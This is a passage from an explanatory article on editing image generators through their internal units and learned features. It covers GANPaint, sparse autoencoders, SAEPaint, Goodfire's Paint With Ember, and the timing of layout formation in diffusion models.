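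Researchers still use rank-one editing. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to correct image classifiers, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares it with a new way to edit language models.

The experiment closest to the door puzzle used a kitchen generator in which adding a window to a wall also made shiny tabletops brighter. Bau and colleagues took 15 pairs of scenes that differed only in whether they had bright windows, and swapped the bright and dim reflections to set the edit's target. After they changed one direction of one layer, adding windows made the reflections dimmer. Torralba, the paper's senior author, told MIT News that learned associations could be "not only located but reversed". The result suggests that the original rule was an association between windows and bright tabletops,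 and that no wider model of light is needed to explain it.

The reflection experiment shows that a rule connecting distant objects can be edited, but it doesn't explain the missing door. The paper's main experiments neither put a door in the sky nor identify the weights that prevent one. A successful edit doesn't prove that training stored a rule as a key and a value, because any matrix can be described as a memory of that kind. Still, the advantage of the restricted direction suggests that the description is useful. Attempts to edit some rules failed altogether, according to MIT News.

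## Are single units the right handles for concepts?

GANPaint's brushes switch units in groups of 20, because most objects in these generators depend on several units. The design is still based on the assumption that units are the right parts to switch. Researchers have since built similar painting tools that use patterns across all the values in a layer. These tools avoid some of the problems of GANPaint's brushes, but tests so far don't show that they are better for every kind of edit.

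### How well concepts line up with units

Crowd workers agreed on a name for only 201 of the 512 units in one layer of the living-room generator, leaving 61 per cent without an agreed name. Each unit received only five to nine descriptions, so a split between "sofa" and "couch" could have left a unit unnamed. Other units may match shapes or textures that have no common name. But some may respond to a mixture of things, and a brush that included them would change more than the user wanted.

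The number of units that match a concept also depends on the generator's design. Bau and colleagues compared three versions of the Progressive GAN. When they gave the discriminator statistics about whole batches of images, the variety of objects, parts and materials matched by units rose by more than 40 per cent. Rescaling the values at each position then raised the number of matching units by 19 per cent. So a generator won't necessarily have a neat set of tree units. In the 2020 paper, they acknowledge that their method depends on training producing units that people can interpret.

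Many units can also match the same object. The living-room layer has 65 sofa units, so a brush that edits 20 of them leaves the other 45 unchanged. Sometimes different units match different parts of an object. The conference-room generator, for example, has separate units for a person's head and body.

The link between a unit and an object can be loose. Unit 314 of the kitchen generator, for example, matches parts of windows. The team compared 800 generated kitchens in which windows covered more than 5 per cent of the picture with 800 in which they didn't. Whether the unit's peak value exceeded a fixed threshold predicted the presence of a large window with 78.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But large windows often appear while the unit is inactive, so other units can probably produce them too.

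The same paper's experiments on a scene classifier give more support to using units as handles for concepts. The team removed the 20 units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts, out of 512 in the last convolutional layer. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 53.5 per cent, close to chance, while accuracy across all 365 scene types hardly changed. When they kept only those 20 units in the layer, ski-resort accuracy was still 77.7 per cent. A few units therefore provided most of the information the classifier needed for that decision. However, the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, so the network still represented "ski resort" by a combination of units.

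### Why this limits a brush

If a concept is spread over more units than the brush contains, erasing it leaves remnants. If a unit serves two concepts, switching it for one also disturbs the other. An invented layer with only two units shows both problems. Suppose trees raise both units equally, while domes raise the first and lower the second. With t for the strength of "tree" at some position and d for the strength of "dome", the values are

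unit 1 = t + d, unit 2 = t − d.

If t is 2 and d is 1, the units have the values 3 and 1. Setting unit 1 to zero leaves 0 and 1, so t is 0.5 and d is −0.5. A quarter of the tree remains and the dome is gone. Setting both units to zero removes the whole tree, but it also removes the dome. Subtracting 2 from both units removes the tree and keeps the dome, because the units become 1 and −1, so t is 0 and d is still 1. The right handle for "tree" is the pattern "both units up together", which mathematicians call a *direction*.

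With two concepts and two units, a designer could have given each concept its own unit. That would be impossible in a real generator if it represents more concepts than it has units, as it might. The *superposition hypothesis* holds that networks fit in the extra concepts by giving each concept a direction and using only a few directions at a time. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) explain in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* that this hypothesis is the main assumption behind *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs).

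A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another network's internal values. It takes the list of values h at one position and rewrites it as a sum:

h ≈ b + s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ.

Each f is a *feature*, a direction with one entry for every value in h. Each s is the strength of that feature at that position, and b is a fixed starting point. The encoder half computes the strengths and sets all but the largest few to zero. The decoder half adds up the features, and training makes the sum as close to h as possible. In the two-unit example, the features would ideally be (1, 1) for trees and (1, −1) for domes.

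Finding features this way requires no labelled segmentations, whereas dissection can only find units for objects that its segmentation network recognises. Someone still has to work out what each feature represents. Tinaz and colleagues do this with a method much like dissection. They detect and outline the objects in generated pictures, and give a feature an object's label if the two overlap enough.

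### SAEPaint

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, usually guided by a text prompt, until a picture remains.

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studies SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that needs only one to four steps. David Bau is a co-author, though Torralba is not. The paper describes the interventions in GAN Dissection as "similar to ours, but on neurons instead of sparse features".

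The team chose four blocks of the model's layers that strongly affected the picture and trained a separate autoencoder on what each block adds to the grid. The grid has 16 × 16 positions, each holding a list of 1,280 values. Each autoencoder learned 5,120 features from 384 million of these lists, and the best ones used up to 160 features at a position.

In their painting tool, SAEPaint, a user generates a picture from a prompt, picks a feature and brushes over a region. At every position under the brush, the software changes the block's contribution Δ to

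Δ′ = Δ + αf,

where f is the feature and α is the strength that the user chose. A negative α subtracts the feature. GANPaint overwrites the values of 20 units, so a faint tree stroke could weaken an existing tree. SAEPaint adds a pattern across all 1,280 values and keeps what was there, so a positive stroke raises the feature's strength wherever it lands. Like the first GAN Paint, SAEPaint edits pictures that the model itself generates, which avoids the inversion problem.

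One feature adds a tiger's fur pattern, and the team painted it across a pirate's face and over a whole cat except for its ears. Others correspond to the buttons on a suit or an animal's lower jaw. One of the four blocks mainly affects composition, another local details, and a third colour and texture. The fourth is hard to interpret. Features in the detail block worked well only where the surroundings suited them, much as GANPaint's door units did. Surkov and colleagues add that success varies with the feature and the picture, and that features for the overall arrangement of a scene are still hard to find and control.

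### Do learned features work better than neurons?

To measure the effects, Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark of 296 examples covering nine types of edit. Each example has two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with a pig. The model generates both pictures from the same noise, and a segmentation network outlines the animal in each. The software ranks the features by how much more active they are in the pig than in the bunny. It then regenerates the bunny while adding the features most typical of the pig and, for this type of edit, subtracting those most typical of the bunny.

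The team compared three ways of making this transfer. The first used between 40 and 640 learned features, and the second used between 12,800 and 204,800 neurons inside the same blocks. The third, *activation steering*, added the blocks' average output for the pig and subtracted their average output for the bunny, without dividing those outputs into parts.

Each result got two scores. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, rated how well the new picture fitted the prompt. LPIPS measured how visibly it differed from the original. A large change makes it easier to fit the prompt, so the useful comparison is how well each method fits the prompt for a given amount of change.

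| Type of edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Add object, delete object, change background | All three methods about equal |
| Change object | Neurons ahead when the picture changes a lot |
| Change content, colour, material or style | Features and steering clearly ahead of neurons |
| Change pose | No method worked well |

Surkov and colleagues summarise this as no significant difference in most categories, but they list exceptions in five of the nine. They attribute the failure on pose to the benchmark's editing method, which essentially adds a constant pattern throughout a region. GANPaint's strokes do something similar, so they might also have trouble turning a chair around.

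The main advantage of learned features was that edits used fewer of them, while the neuron method used 320 times as many parts at both its smallest and largest settings. The largest setting used all 204,800 neurons in the four blocks. A person could look through 40 features to see what an edit changes, but not 12,800 neurons.

The results are weaker evidence against GANPaint's units, because the benchmark's neurons are different from GAN units. A GAN unit is part of the grid itself, while the benchmark's neurons are intermediate values inside a block, each of which adds its own pattern to the block's output. The closest equivalent of a GAN unit would be one of the 1,280 values in that output, but the team didn't test those values separately. The blocks also contain attention layers, which add to the output without going through these neurons. Features and steering can change that part of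 the output directly and the neuron method can't, which might explain some of why it did worse on colour and style.

Steering also did about as well as the learned features, so the benchmark gives little reason to think that dividing the output into features improves the edited picture. Neuronpedia's *AxBench* page, from Stanford's language-processing group, reports that in language models even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering. But a feature can go into a menu and work without an example of the desired result, whereas steering needs one, as GANPaint Studio did when it copied a dome's style from a reference picture.

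### Paint With Ember

Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, released a painting tool called Paint With Ember in 2025. It also uses SDXL Turbo, but works only in the block that determines composition. The evidence for how well it works comes from Goodfire's own account, *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, which gives examples but doesn't compare the tool with brushes made from units.

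The user paints on a canvas of 16 × 16 patches. Goodfire's sparse autoencoder has 10,240 features, and hundreds of them may be active in one picture, too many for a convenient set of brushes. The software therefore groups them into *factors*, usually between three and eight per picture. It approximates a table of every feature's strength in every patch as the product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers. One gives the strength of each factor in each patch, and the other gives the mix of features in each factor. A picture of a galloping horse, for example, yields factors for the horse, the grassy field and the trees behind. Painting or erasing changes the first table, while editing the second changes what the brush draws, for example by turning a sailboat into a ship with large sails.

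A GANPaint brush uses the same 20 units for every picture, while Goodfire's software forms new groups for each one. Both need groups because one concept can be spread over many units or, in Goodfire's case, many features of a sparse autoencoder. No single feature represented a whole cat's head. The autoencoder had learned separate features for cats' eyes, close-ups of their faces and the fur around them, and a suitable blend of features produced a convincing head. When Goodfire painted with only the strongest feature in the blend, it got a strange creature.

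Some features represent actions, and these adapt to whatever they are applied to. When a feature for putting one's hands on one's face in distress was applied to a monkey and a Minecraft character, the monkey used its paws and the character used its block-shaped arms, and neither grew human hands. Painting a "fighting" feature between two animals made them face each other and bare their teeth. GANPaint's door units similarly produced a different door for each building. This flexibility is therefore not a reason to prefer units over learned directions, since later layers can adapt both to their surroundings.

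The features' labels are not always reliable. Goodfire had a language model name each feature from three pictures that SDXL Turbo generated with that feature turned up. The company found that this gave misleading labels for features that mark a position, such as the corners of the picture, because a position by itself has no appearance. People made a comparable mistake when they named a GAN unit "sofa" even though it was active mostly on ceilings.

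In a later article, *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, Goodfire says that researchers had initially hoped each direction would be a single concept, but that straight lines have turned out not to be the universal "atoms" of these networks. For example, a car that keeps turning eventually faces the way it started, so a network might represent the car's angle as a circle. Moving along a straight line would never bring the car back to its starting angle.

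### When the layout becomes fixed

A brush has to act at the right layer in a GAN, and in a diffusion model that takes many steps, it also has to act at the right time. Tinaz and colleagues studied this in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model, which they ran for 50 steps. They trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of the process.

Before the first step was complete, the team could use the features to predict roughly where each object in the prompt would appear, although the model's estimate of the final picture showed nothing recognisable. To test whether the features also caused the layout, they tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. For the prompt "An apple in a basket", they added the apple features in the bottom right quarter and subtracted them everywhere else, and apples appeared only in that quarter.

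The team could control layout this way in the early stage. By the middle, the composition was settled, but they could still change the style. At the end, they could change only minor details of texture. GANPaint's generators follow a similar order from layer to layer, with objects before edges and colours. Surkov and colleagues saw the same progression across the blocks of SDXL Turbo.

Newer image models often use a different internal design, the *diffusion transformer*. Surkov and colleagues made a version of SAEPaint for one of these models, FLUX, using 12,288 features from a single layer. They add the chosen feature at that layer and every later one, and in their examples this changes the picture. *D-Scope* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to steer diffusion transformers, and *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to erase concepts from diffusion models.

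*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) uses concepts chosen in advance for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and reserves a separate set of ten numbers for each. The researchers train on about 1,500 prompts and remove a concept by setting its ten numbers to zero. The edit acts on the model's representation of the text prompt, so a user can't aim it at one part of the picture as with a brush. It also changes more of the picture than the chosen concept, even though each concept has its own numbers.
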